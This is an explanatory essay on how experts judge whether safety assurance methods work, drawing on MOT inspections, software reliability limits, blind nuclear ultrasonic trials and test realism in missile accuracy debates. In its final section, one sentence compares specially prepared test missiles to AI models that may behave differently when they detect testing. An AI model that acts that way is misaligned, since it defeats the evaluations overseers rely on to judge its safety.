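# Building expert consensus on which safety assurance methods work

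## What it means for an assurance method to work

An assurance method is any procedure that people use to justify confidence that a system is safe. Examples include inspections, laboratory tests, mathematical proofs, audits and the evaluations that AI developers run on new models. People use the results to make major decisions, such as whether an aircraft type enters service or a reactor restarts. In many fields, experts decide by consensus which methods give good enough evidence for such decisions. That consensus may take the form of a published standard, a regulator's guidance or a panel's report.

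Whether a method works is a separate question from whether experts agree about it. Experts can agree on a procedure that nobody has shown to work, or disagree for years about one that works well.

### Two everyday examples

Cars more than three years old in Great Britain need a yearly roadworthiness inspection, the MOT. Garages carried out more than 42.5 million of these inspections in the year to March 2026, according to the *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) of the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), the government agency that oversees them. Each year, DVSA examiners retest a random sample of cars at the garages that tested them. In 2023-24 they retested 1,487 cars and disagreed with 13.7% of the results, a figure that the motoring magazine What Car? obtained through a freedom of information request and published in *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars*. In 10.7%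 of cases the garage had passed a car that the examiners would have failed, and in 3.0% it had failed a car that they would have passed.

Those numbers measure how often two sets of trained people reach the same verdict on the same car. If the examiners are right, the numbers also show how often garages miss faults or report false ones. They do not show whether the MOT prevents crashes, because two testers could agree while both looked at the wrong parts of the car.

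Pressing the test button on a household smoke alarm makes it sound if the circuitry, horn and battery are working, as the manufacturer Kidde explains in *How can I tell if my smoke alarm is working?*. The test uses no smoke, so an alarm whose sensor has drifted badly could still pass. Professional installers therefore run several tests, which Hammerberg (2022) describes in *Tried and Tested*. A functional test confirms that the detector reports to the control unit, a smoke entry test that it goes into alarm when it should, and a sensitivity test that it responds within its listed range.

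*Efficacy* is how well a method does what people rely on it to do, such as finding the faults that matter. It usually depends on both how many real faults the method finds and how often it reports faults that aren't there. *Reliability* is whether different people or laboratories get the same result when they use the method on the same object. The MOT retests mostly measure reliability. *Validity* is whether the method measures what its users say it measures, in the conditions where they will use the result. For example, pressing a smoke alarm's test button is a valid way to check the battery but a poor way to check whether the alarm detects smoke.

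*Regulatory acceptance* means that a regulator has agreed to let a method's results support a given decision, normally within a stated context of use. A regulator can accept a method without any demonstration of its efficacy. *Design for Validation*, a paper on digital flight systems, recounts that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on flight-critical software. Its head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that the authority could not fully verify that software.

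### Four things to agree about

Experts who say they agree about a method may mean any of four things, which the MOT test illustrates. They may agree on *terms*, such as what counts as a defective tyre. They may agree on *practice*, meaning how a tester examines the tyre and records the result. They may go further and agree on *efficacy*, meaning how often testers who follow the procedure catch a bad tyre and how often they fail a good one. Or they may agree on *sufficiency*, meaning whether a method with that record is enough to let a car back on the road for another year. Evidence alone cannot settle sufficiency, which also depends on how much risk people will accept and what they will pay to reduce it.

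People easily mistake agreement on which practices to follow for agreement that those practices work. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter development practices for more critical software, and engineers in many industries follow it. Yet Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that those engineers still did not agree on what following the practices allows anyone to claim about the finished system. Littlewood and Strigini also found little hard evidence that the practices improve the odds of success. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false.

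### The unplanned experiment

In May 2014, a workshop in Newcastle upon Tyne discussed how to find out whether standards for safety-critical software work. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the workshop's organisers, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2015), starts from developers' usual argument that such software is fit for use because it conforms to a recognised standard. Most requirements in these standards bear only indirectly on safety. For example, a developer must show that someone reviewed the software requirements, or that testing exercised a certain share of the code. If nobody knows whether meeting such requirements makes software safe, relying on them is an experiment in which developers build the software and find out afterwards whether the systems containing it are safe. Unless developers, operators and regulators choose in advance what data to collect, the experiment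 is unplanned and will probably teach them little.

Graydon and Holloway do not dispute that aviation follows such standards and has an excellent safety record, but they find this unconvincing as evidence that the standards work. Careful developers might produce safe software and also conform to standards, without the standards causing the safety. No one has measured the correlation between conformance and safety, and doing so would be hard. Many systems see too little use to reveal how often very rare events happen, standards go through several versions, and anecdotes about lenient assessors suggest that the same text leads to different practice in different places. Even a sound historical result might not apply to a new system with a more complex processor or more autonomy.

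The workshop produced four candidate definitions of "works," and Graydon and Holloway report no wide agreement on any of them.

Under the most demanding definition, a standard works if using it reduces and bounds the uncertainty in a claim about how the software behaves or what it contributes to safety. Graydon and Holloway consider this definition the most relevant to deciding whether to deploy a system, but they judge that too little is known to say whether any standard meets it. Under a narrower definition, a standard works if developers who use it make fewer of certain known mistakes or catch more of them. This is easier to check, but the list of mistakes comes from past systems and may not include what goes wrong in a novel one.

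The other two definitions attribute the benefit to a standard's effect on people. A standard might work by promoting competence, either by teaching developers good practice or by keeping incompetent firms out of the market. (Several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.) Or it might work by giving certifiers leverage, because an assessor who can withhold a certificate can press for a safer design even where the standard is vague. A standard could therefore be a poor guide to building software but still improve safety when a capable assessor applies it, and a study of the text alone would miss this.

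A survey of experts can show how assessors interpret a requirement, but it would not settle whether a method works, because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, opinions about the efficacy of a testing technique might not reflect its actual efficacy. They see more promise in experiments, such as planting defects in a program and counting how many of them reviewers find. However, it is difficult to recruit working professionals for these experiments and to persuade sceptics that results from a small specimen program apply to their own field.

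McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, a paper for the same workshop, goes further, arguing that it is infeasible to establish a direct link between standards and accidents. Standards arise from a social process, he writes, and do not reflect what any company does. He proposes a more modest test of whether the higher assurance levels within a standard reduce uncertainty more than the lower ones, as they should. Experts could begin with a paper review and move on to experiments and company data if that looked worthwhile. McDermid suspects that some published standards would fail this test.

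### Why operating experience rarely decides

Counting failures in service is a seemingly direct way to judge a system and the methods behind it, but it is impractical when failures are very rare. The system would have to run for too long before enough of them occurred.

Suppose that each trial of a system fails with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper bound on *p*, look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

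(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than about 3/*n*. A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the surgeons Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied this rule, from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any of the series had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel, but the upper bounds on the rate of these outcomes still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

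A commonly quoted target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Treating each hour as a trial, a tester would need *n* = 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would cut this to 340 years. The target is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that it leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure in 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board. The official requirement did not count software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers quantify the other risks.

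Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter case, software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

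Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts. One shortcut is to fix bugs as testing reveals them and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs, and assuming the trend continued throughout, they found that exposing the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the most frequent faults tend to be fixed first, and the rest hardly ever appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

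Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, their small failure probabilities multiply into a tiny one. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. For very safe systems, testing cannot show that failures are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the true rate at which two versions fail together is once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of hundreds.

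The limit varies between systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers could feed it ten inputs a second. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software failure in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Cheaper computing has also helped. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but this shifts the doubt to whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the method for checking each answer.

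How much confidence a failure-free run justifies also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. In the 1993 analysis by Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who starts from ignorance and watches a system run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will last another *t* hours. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation. An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds on a million, must more or less believe from the start that the system will last a million hours.

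Littlewood and Strigini consider several possible sources for that belief. One is the developer's track record. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an assessor with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten straight successes there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. Another is mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though in their judgement not dramatically.

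### Confidence that there are no faults

Two decades later, Littlewood, Strigini and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a way around the problem in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). They note that assessors of safety-critical software do not expect to find faults during the final checks, and would doubt the whole development process if they did. On their account, the checks provide confidence that the software contains no dangerous faults.

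Let *q* be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and *f* the probability that it fails on any one flight if it is not. The chance of getting through *n* flights without a failure is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)^*n*

The second term shrinks as the number of flights *n* grows, but the first stays constant. If the assurance work justifies a *q* of 0.99, the chance that no aircraft of the type suffers such a failure is at least 99%, however many flights the fleet makes.

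Certifiers will also want some protection in case the software does have faults, and Rushby and colleagues look for it in operating experience. The total number of flights might reach a hundred million or more, while flight tests before certification might supply a thousand. They argue that the certifier needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. They call this "bootstrapping". It fits current practice in aviation, but it also means that early flights with passengers aboard are part of the test.

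Everything then depends on *q*, and Rushby and colleagues propose two ways to estimate it. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives in DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives target. The other is to count the systems in service that have never failed in that way. They would also ask certifiers whether the completed model seems plausible. They concede that both ways of estimating *q* have weaknesses, but only the count bears directly on whether the method works, because certifiers' answers show what certifiers believe. The count requires a long record, however. Under the 1993 track-record formula, reaching 0.99 from ignorance would take 98 consecutive earlier products without dangerous faults.

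### From trial to revision

Service experience usually accumulates too slowly to settle whether a method works, so fields have had to build agreement from less direct evidence. A complete process starts with a trial, in which people apply the method to objects whose true condition the organisers know, as nuclear inspectors did with deliberately flawed test pieces. Experts then judge whether the objects and participants were enough like those in real use. A committee writes down what its members can agree on, and a regulator or customer accepts the results for a stated purpose. People revise these conclusions when an accident, new data or a new technology gives them reason to. Few fields have taken these steps in order. Software engineers wrote their standards, and regulators accepted conformance with them, before researchers had run more than a few of the experiments that Graydon and Holloway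 thought necessary.

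## Blind trials against known faults in nuclear inspection

Nuclear plant operators regularly use ultrasound to search their pipes and reactor vessels for cracks. In the early 1970s the industry trusted these inspections largely because inspectors followed detailed written rules. Blind trials then showed that inspectors who followed the rules missed many cracks. By 1989 the American industry had agreed to base its trust on performance demonstration instead. Inspectors must now find known flaws in test pieces before anyone accepts their results from a plant.

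### How ultrasonic inspection works

An inspector moves a probe over the outside of a pipe near a weld, sending pulses of high-frequency sound into the steel. A crack reflects some of the sound, and the delay before the echo returns gives the distance to the crack. Other features, such as the uneven inner edge of a weld, also reflect sound, and coarse-grained steel scatters it. The inspector therefore has to detect the echo and decide whether a crack caused it.

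In the United States, committees of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) write the inspection rules as part of a code for boilers and pressure vessels. Section XI of the code, first issued in 1970, covers nuclear plants in service. Early editions told inspectors in detail how to calibrate their instruments, which angles to use and which echoes to record. The premise was that detailed rules would make inspections reliable, but nobody had tested whether they did, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history and explanation of the later rules, *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013).

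Qualification was also loose. Employers certified their own inspectors under a non-binding guideline. An instrument counted as qualified if it was calibrated and its readings were linear. Written procedures rarely explained how to tell a crack's echo from a harmless one.

### The first trials and the missed cracks

A blind trial of an inspection method needs test pieces with known flaws. The organisers make steel plates or lengths of pipe, implant flaws in some of them, and give the pieces to several teams who do not know where the flaws are. Afterwards the organisers can cut up the pieces to check what flaws they contained.

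The Pressure Vessel Research Council, an American research body, ran such trials between 1971 and 1978. They produced the first data indicating that ultrasonic procedures were less reliable than "expert" opinion had suggested. The international Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC) followed. Its first round, from 1976 to 1979, used thick plates of reactor vessel steel that the council supplied, and performance differed substantially between types of flaw and between procedures. The second round, from 1980 to 1985, tested more procedures and studied how well teams measured flaws. The third, from 1986 to 1996, covered pipe welds, welds between different metals, steam generator tubes and human factors. The NRC history concludes from the PISC work that procedures meeting only ASME's minimum requirements were not reliable.

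In 1975 the NRC shut down every boiling water reactor in the country for inspection after leaks revealed stress corrosion cracking. Inspections at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State missed large cracks in the recirculation pipes, and the cracks leaked.

A leak proves that inspectors missed a crack, but it doesn't reveal their detection rate, because nobody knows how many cracks they found for each one they missed or how many others remain in the pipes. Trials with implanted flaws can measure the detection rate if the flaws and working conditions resemble the real ones.

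### The Piping Inspection Round Robin

The most detailed American trial took place in 1981 at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, with NRC funding. *Piping Inspection Round Robin* (Heasler and Doctor, 1996) describes how seven teams from commercial inspection companies examined about 80 pieces of welded pipe. The organisers wanted typical teams, neither the most nor the least experienced. Each full set of tests had 253 inspections and took a team three weeks, working eleven hours a day, six days a week. The teams made more than 1,500 inspections in total.

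To keep the trials blind, technicians mounted each piece in a holder that hid its inner surface, and usually masked one side of the weld. The pieces looked alike and arrived in random order. Even the observer who watched each inspection did not know what the pieces contained.

To score the results, Heasler and Doctor divided the welds into three-inch lengths, which they did not mark on the pipe. A reported crack counted as a detection if the length contained a crack and as a false call if it did not.

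| Pipe and type of crack | Position of probe | Cracks found, from smallest size class to largest | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel with stainless lining, thermal fatigue | Results combined | 88%, 87%, 97%, 97% | 1% |
| Wrought stainless steel, stress corrosion | Same side of weld as crack | 38%, 68% | 3% |
| Wrought stainless steel, stress corrosion | Opposite side | 8%, 16% | 13% |
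| Wrought stainless steel, thermal fatigue | Same side | 17%, 27%, 59% | 3% |
| Wrought stainless steel, thermal fatigue | Opposite side | 18%, 10%, 21% | 13% |
| Cast stainless steel, thermal fatigue | Same side | 3%, 20%, 24%, 10% | 4% |
| Cast stainless steel, thermal fatigue | Opposite side | 13%, 36%, 0%, 20% | 13% |

Using the same method, the same companies found nearly all the larger cracks in lined carbon steel and made few false calls, but Heasler and Doctor judged their performance on cast stainless steel little better than guessing. A single detection rate for ultrasonic inspection would have hidden this difference. Some of the cast steel figures rest on only 10 to 16 inspections, which may be why they vary so much.

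In wrought stainless steel, detection of the larger stress corrosion cracks fell from 68% to 16% when the crack was on the far side of the weld from the probe and the sound had to cross the coarse-grained weld metal. This is a practical problem because a valve or pump next to a weld often leaves room for the probe on only one side.

Teams missed some cracks because they misinterpreted the echoes they had recorded. They had to record suspicious echoes and then mark each one as a crack or not a crack. With the probe on the opposite side, they recorded an echo from 59% of the largest thermal fatigue cracks in wrought steel but called only 21% of them cracks. Reporting every recorded echo would not have solved this, because teams also recorded echoes from 43% of the blank lengths.

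The teams were worse at measuring the cracks than at finding them. Their depth estimates correlated poorly with the true depths, which a plant's engineers need to know to decide whether a cracked pipe can stay in service.

The trial also tested an improved procedure that laboratory staff had written after extensive experiments and trained the teams to use. It made no significant overall difference to detection, although there was weak evidence that it helped with medium-sized cracks in lined carbon steel. Heasler and Doctor thought the most probable reason was that the training had been too short for inspectors to learn the new skills. The NRC concluded more broadly from its research at the laboratory that better instructions alone would not make inspections reliable.

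### Were the implanted cracks realistic?

One objection to trials with implanted flaws is that real flaws are different. Cracks made in a laboratory could be easier or harder to find than cracks that grow in a plant, and either difference would make the detection rate misleading. The same problem arises wherever people test a method on planted faults.

The organisers of the 1981 trial had partly tested this themselves. They hoped to use thermal fatigue cracks, which are cheap to make to a chosen design, as substitutes for stress corrosion cracks, so they included both types in wrought stainless steel to compare them. The two were not equivalent. With the probe on the same side as the crack, teams found 17% of small thermal fatigue cracks but 38% of small stress corrosion cracks. For medium-sized cracks, the rates were 27% and 68%.

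Heasler and Doctor explain that the faces of the thermal fatigue cracks press tightly together, so some of the sound passes through. They concluded that these cracks could still serve as conservative substitutes for stress corrosion cracks, since an inspector who can find the former should also find the latter. The thermal fatigue cracks are therefore suitable for a demanding examination, but the teams' detection rates on them probably understate how well the teams would have done on stress corrosion cracks in a plant.

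The organisers had also machined a few notches into one type of pipe as an easy check. If a team missed a notch, the peculiarities of laboratory cracks could hardly explain it. Even with the probe on the near side, the teams found 88% of the large notches but only 54% of the medium ones.

Other features of the trial could have biased the results in either direction. The organisers ground the welds flat, which made scanning easier than on a rough weld, but some senior inspectors said they had never inspected an unground weld in the field. Half of the comparison was meant to recreate awkward working positions and protective clothing, yet these conditions had no significant effect on detection. Heasler and Doctor suggest that highly motivated teams could cope with them. Teams that know they are in a trial may be more motivated than teams on an ordinary shift.

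The reference crack sizes were also imperfect, because the organisers could not grow cracks to exact sizes and had to measure them afterwards. In wrought stainless steel, ultrasonic measurements proved inaccurate, so the organisers opened up the cracks to find their true depths, and found small extra cracks around some of the intended ones. In lined carbon steel, they cut up only three of the 16 cracks. The ultrasonic estimates agreed well with the depths of those three, so they accepted the estimates for the rest. In cast stainless steel, they cut up two cracks, and one that they had estimated at 30% of the wall thickness reached only 15.6%. They left the others intact for later studies, reasoning that detection in this material was so poor that exact depths would add little.

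The scoring rules could affect the results as much as the cracks did. In lined carbon steel, many cracks lay almost on the centre line of the weld. A team that found one but placed it slightly on the wrong side of the line scored a miss, and the detection rate for one size class was 63%. When Heasler and Doctor combined the two sides of the weld into one scoring area, that rate rose to 97%.

### How the industry agreed on a test

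The NRC started a research programme on inspection reliability in 1977, and in January 1981 a letter based on that research recommended performance demonstrations. A 1982 bulletin required inspection companies to show that they could detect stress corrosion cracks in wrought stainless steel pipes. A training and testing programme developed at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, but at first it qualified only people and did not separately test their equipment or procedures.

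In October 1984 the NRC's staff and advisers discussed a draft of a wider qualification scheme at a meeting in Bethesda, Maryland. The following month they took it to a workshop in nearby Rockville, attended by more than 60 people from the industry, the ASME committees and regulators, including some from abroad. According to the NRC history, those present agreed that inspections needed major improvement and that qualification might be the answer. They differed over who should write the requirements. The NRC had planned to issue its own regulatory guide, but representatives of the industry and ASME asked it to let the ASME committees develop the rules from the draft, and the committees did so.

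ASME set up a task group whose mailing list included utilities, reactor manufacturers, inspection companies, insurers, government laboratories and the NRC. Over 15 months the group met seven times, and each of its three subgroups met ten times. It submitted its proposal in February 1986. The committee above it hesitated over what form the rules should take, then split them into an appendix on training and another on performance demonstration. The second, Appendix VIII, was approved in 1989, more than four years after the Rockville workshop. People at several levels of ASME resisted the scheme, though they objected more to its mechanics than to its substance.

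Earlier editions had specified how to calibrate an instrument, but Appendix VIII allowed any calibration method that the procedure described, as long as the inspector, equipment and procedure together passed the test. Committee members therefore no longer had to agree on technique, but they still had to agree on which flaws to include in the test, how many a candidate could miss and how many false calls to allow.

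They did not settle who would run the tests. American utilities paid for a joint programme, begun in 1991 and administered by the Electric Power Research Institute. The industry that needed qualified inspectors was therefore funding and running their examination. As of 2013, the ASME code contained no requirements for the organisation in charge.

### Working out a pass mark

Suppose that a candidate must find at least eight of ten flaws, and let *d* be the candidate's true detection rate. If each flaw is equally hard and the results are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of finding eight, nine and ten:

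45*d*^8(1 − *d*)^2 + 10*d*^9(1 − *d*) + *d*^10

There are 45 ways to miss two flaws out of ten, 10 ways to miss one, and one way to miss none. An inspector who finds half of all flaws therefore has a chance of (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 5%, of finding at least eight. For an inspector who finds 90% of flaws, the chance is 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349, or about 93%.

| True detection rate | Passes 4 of 5 | Passes 8 of 10 | Passes 9 of 10 |
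|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 53% | 38% | 15% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 38% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 74% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% | 91% |

Nearly one in five inspectors who miss half of the cracks would pass a test with five flaws. With ten flaws, about one in twenty would pass, and good inspectors would be no more likely to fail. However, more than a third of inspectors with a detection rate of 70% would still pass the 8-of-10 test. Candidates who fail and retake the test also get another chance to pass by luck.

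The candidate must pass a separate test for false calls. Appendix VIII requires at least twice as many blank lengths as flawed ones, so a test with ten flaws needs at least 20 blanks. Suppose the candidate may wrongly call up to three of the blanks cracked. An inspector who finds half the flaws and makes false calls on a fifth of the blanks would then pass both tests about 2% of the time. One who finds 90% of the flaws and makes false calls on 5% of the blanks would pass both more than 90% of the time.

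The 8-of-10 mark is one of those in use. Appendix VIII provides a range of test sizes, partly so that candidates cannot work out how many flaws remain. It also adds conditions for particular kinds of flaw. For example, if a procedure is meant to find stress corrosion cracks, at least four of the flaws must be stress corrosion cracks taken from real plants, and the candidate may miss only one. The task group wanted inspectors with a detection rate of at least 80% and a false call rate below 20% to be very likely to pass, and those with a detection rate below 50% and a false call rate above 20% to have less than a 3% chance. By the formula above, however, an inspector with a detection rate of exactly 80% would fail the detection part of an 8-of-10 test about a third of the time.

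The task group considered a stricter design that would show, at a stated confidence level, that each candidate who passed had more than a given detection rate. To show a rate above 90% with 90% confidence, a candidate would have to find all of 22 flaws, because 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. Someone who finds 95% of flaws would fail that test about two times in three. Allowing some misses would be fairer to good inspectors but would require more flaws, and realistic test pieces are expensive, particularly for reactor vessels. The group therefore settled for a screening test and assumed that candidates would already have extensive training and experience.

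A procedure must now pass a harder test than an inspector. At first, one inspector's pass qualified the inspector, the equipment and the procedure together. In some cases only one person could pass with a particular procedure, which suggested that success depended mainly on the person's skill. ASME therefore changed the rules to require the equivalent of three personnel tests for a new procedure, with every flaw detected, for example 30 out of 30. Results from several successful candidates can be combined to meet this requirement. A perfect score shows that people using the procedure can detect each flaw, but not that every qualified inspector will.

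The pass marks reflected practical concerns as well as evidence. Members of the task group worried that too difficult a test would leave the industry with too few inspectors. They could point to Simonen and Woo (1984), who had estimated that replacing poor teams with good ones would reduce the probability of leaks more than replacing good teams with hypothetical advanced ones. This supported a test designed mainly to remove the worst performers.

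The pass marks for measuring cracks depended even more on what candidates could achieve. The first test for measuring the depth of stress corrosion cracks had no pass mark until about 30 candidates had taken it. The organisers then chose criteria partly so that a reasonable number would pass. For length, the original rule allowed an error of no more than one inch on any flaw. Candidates found this very hard to meet, so ASME replaced it with a limit of 0.75 inches on the typical error (the root mean square) across all the flaws. The committee reasoned that crack length has little effect on pipe strength. According to the NRC history, the analysis behind the new limit went to ASME's committees but was never formally published.

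### Whether inspection improved

Two more trials of stainless steel pipe inspection followed, a smaller American one in the mid-1980s and part of the third PISC round in 1989 and 1990. The NRC's *A Comparison of Three Round Robin Studies…* (2003), by Heasler and Doctor, compares them with the 1981 trial and finds that detection clearly improved from each trial to the next. The comparison covers only inspections with good access to the weld, so it gives an upper bound on performance. The trials also used different flaws and different rules, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better inspectors.

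The NRC history reports higher detection rates in qualification tests up to 2001 than in the three trials, even when candidates who failed are included. This is good evidence that the inspectors who came forward for testing had become more capable. It is weaker evidence about their work in plants, because they were taking an exam they needed to pass.

Heasler and Doctor also separated the variation in the trial results into differences between teams, differences between flaws and random error. In two of the three trials, some flaws were much harder to find than others for all teams. This weakens the common proposal to inspect important welds twice. If a team finds 70% of cracks and a second team's misses are independent of the first's, the two together should find 91%. But suppose that half of the cracks are easy, with a detection rate of 95%, and half are hard, with a rate of 45%. The average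 is still 70%, but two inspections would find only about 85%, because both teams tend to miss the same hard cracks. Knight and Leveson had found the same problem in separately written programs, which failed on the same inputs.

Qualified inspections have continued to miss cracks. At the North Anna plant in Virginia, an inspection missed stress corrosion cracking in a weld joining two different metals. Workers discovered five cracks only when preparing the weld for a reinforcing layer. Inspectors have probably also mistaken harmless flaws from the original welding for new cracks, which led to expensive and unnecessary repairs. The task group had concentrated on cracks that start at a surface during service, and Appendix VIII did not require candidates to show that they could tell such cracks from welding flaws.

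The NRC history recommends checking candidates' training and experience before they take the test, because the test's statistics are based on the assumption that only prepared people take it. It also recommends analysing the industry's database of qualification results, which was then the only source of information on inspectors' abilities across all the types of component covered. By 2013 nobody was analysing it regularly.

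### The European combination of trials and argument

European countries have generally relied less on blind trials alone. The European Network for Inspection Qualification (ENIQ) methodology, now in its fifth issue (2026), combines trials on test pieces with a *technical justification*, a written case for why the procedure should find the flaws that matter. The case can draw on physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory measurements and earlier trials.

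The written case addresses a weakness of the American test, which is that ten flaws can represent only a few of the possible combinations of size, angle, position and material. If engineers can show which combinations give the weakest echoes, they can put those in the test pieces and argue that the procedure will also find flaws that are easier to detect. The argument can also cover flaws that are too expensive to manufacture.

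However, experts have to judge the argument, so their opinion regains some of the influence that blind trials had reduced. If the engineers misunderstand how a type of crack reflects sound, their written case and their choice of test pieces may contain the same mistake. North Anna shows that American inspections can depend on such arguments too. The problems investigators identified there included the probe's design, the use of manual inspection, the quality of the technical justification and the way the plant had used a mock-up of its own weld.

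## How experts judge whether a test represents the real world

Anyone who relies on a test assumes that it resembles the situation it stands in for. The organisers of the nuclear inspection trials could partly check this resemblance by comparing two kinds of implanted crack. Often nobody can make such a check, so experts have to judge the resemblance. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied these judgements by following disputes among specialists over what the same results meant.

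### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, using large aluminium bars that should vibrate faintly as a wave passes. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing convincing. The sociologist Harry Collins, who began his fieldwork among these physicists in 1972, noticed that these failures did not by themselves settle whether Weber had detected the waves.

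Collins (2016) explains why in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*. Experimenting depends on skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has done an experiment properly is that it gives the right result. But whether a good detector should register waves depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists need a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*. The organisers of the pipe trials avoided it because they could cut the steel open.

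Physicists tried to break the circle by calibration. They applied electrostatic pulses of known energy to the bars and checked how well each group's equipment and analysis detected them. Weber's analysis did worse than his critics'. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argues that this need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that an electrostatic pulse mimics a gravitational wave, but he accepted the pulses as a fair substitute. Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 no one but Weber believed that he had seen the waves, though Weber never changed his mind.

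The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks the physicists had better reasons for rejecting Weber's claim than this account suggests. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), he defends calibration as one of several sound reasons. Critics had also found a programming error that produced false signals in Weber's data. And Weber had reported simultaneous signals at two laboratories, but he had mixed up the time zones, and the recordings he compared were more than four hours apart. His method had found coincidences between unrelated recordings, which was a reason to doubt it regardless of the dispute over electrostatic pulses.

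Trevor Pinch, another sociologist, extended the point about substitutes to technology in *Testing – One, Two, Three… Testing!* (1993). Engineers use a machine's test results to predict how it will perform in later use, and the prediction holds only if test and use are similar in the ways that matter. Test and use are never alike in every respect, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore. A critic can nearly always name another difference, so the practical issue is whether anyone can show that it changes the result.

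### Missile tests over the Pacific

The United States tests its land-based nuclear missiles by firing them from Vandenberg, California, towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war with the Soviet Union, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, examines the argument over whether the Pacific flights showed how accurate the missiles would be in wartime.

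The doubters had varied motives. Supporters of bomber aircraft had questioned missiles since the 1960s. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told senators that neither side could be highly confident of a successful first strike, because nobody would know how accurate the missiles were in real conditions. The journalists Andrew and Alexander Cockburn brought the dispute to a wider public in 1980 with *The Myth of Missile Accuracy*, an article in The New York Review of Books based on interviews with scientists and former officials. J. Edward Anderson, an engineer who had worked on inertial navigation, developed the technical case for doubt in the early 1980s.

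The Cockburns concentrated on *bias*, the distance between the centre of a scatter of missiles and the centre of the target. A missile's instruments can detect the push of its engines but not the pull of gravity, so its computer relies on a stored model of the Earth's gravitational field. If the model is slightly wrong along a route, every missile on that route will drift the same way. Engineers can find and correct such an error on a route where they have flown missiles many times, but they had never flown one along the Arctic route.

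A simple calculation shows why bias matters so much. Let *C* be the radius around the centre of the scatter within which half the warheads land, and *R* the distance within which a warhead destroys a missile silo. If the scatter follows a circular bell curve centred on the target, the chance of destroying the silo is

1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)^2)

If *R* is 300 metres and *C* is 200 metres, for example, the chance is 79%. If the same scatter is centred 300 metres from the silo, the chance falls to about 38%. More flights to Kwajalein would improve the estimate of *C* but provide no information about a bias specific to the Arctic route.

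Critics also suspected that test missiles received special preparation, much as people now worry that AI models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Defenders replied that the Air Force drew the missiles from operational silos and that satellites had mapped the gravitational field well enough to correct for its effects. Outsiders found these answers hard to check because the test data were among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

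In 1974 the Air Force sought money to make the tests more realistic by launching Minuteman missiles from their operational base in Montana, but Congress refused. Even those flights would have gone west to the Pacific, so someone would still have had to argue that the route made no difference.

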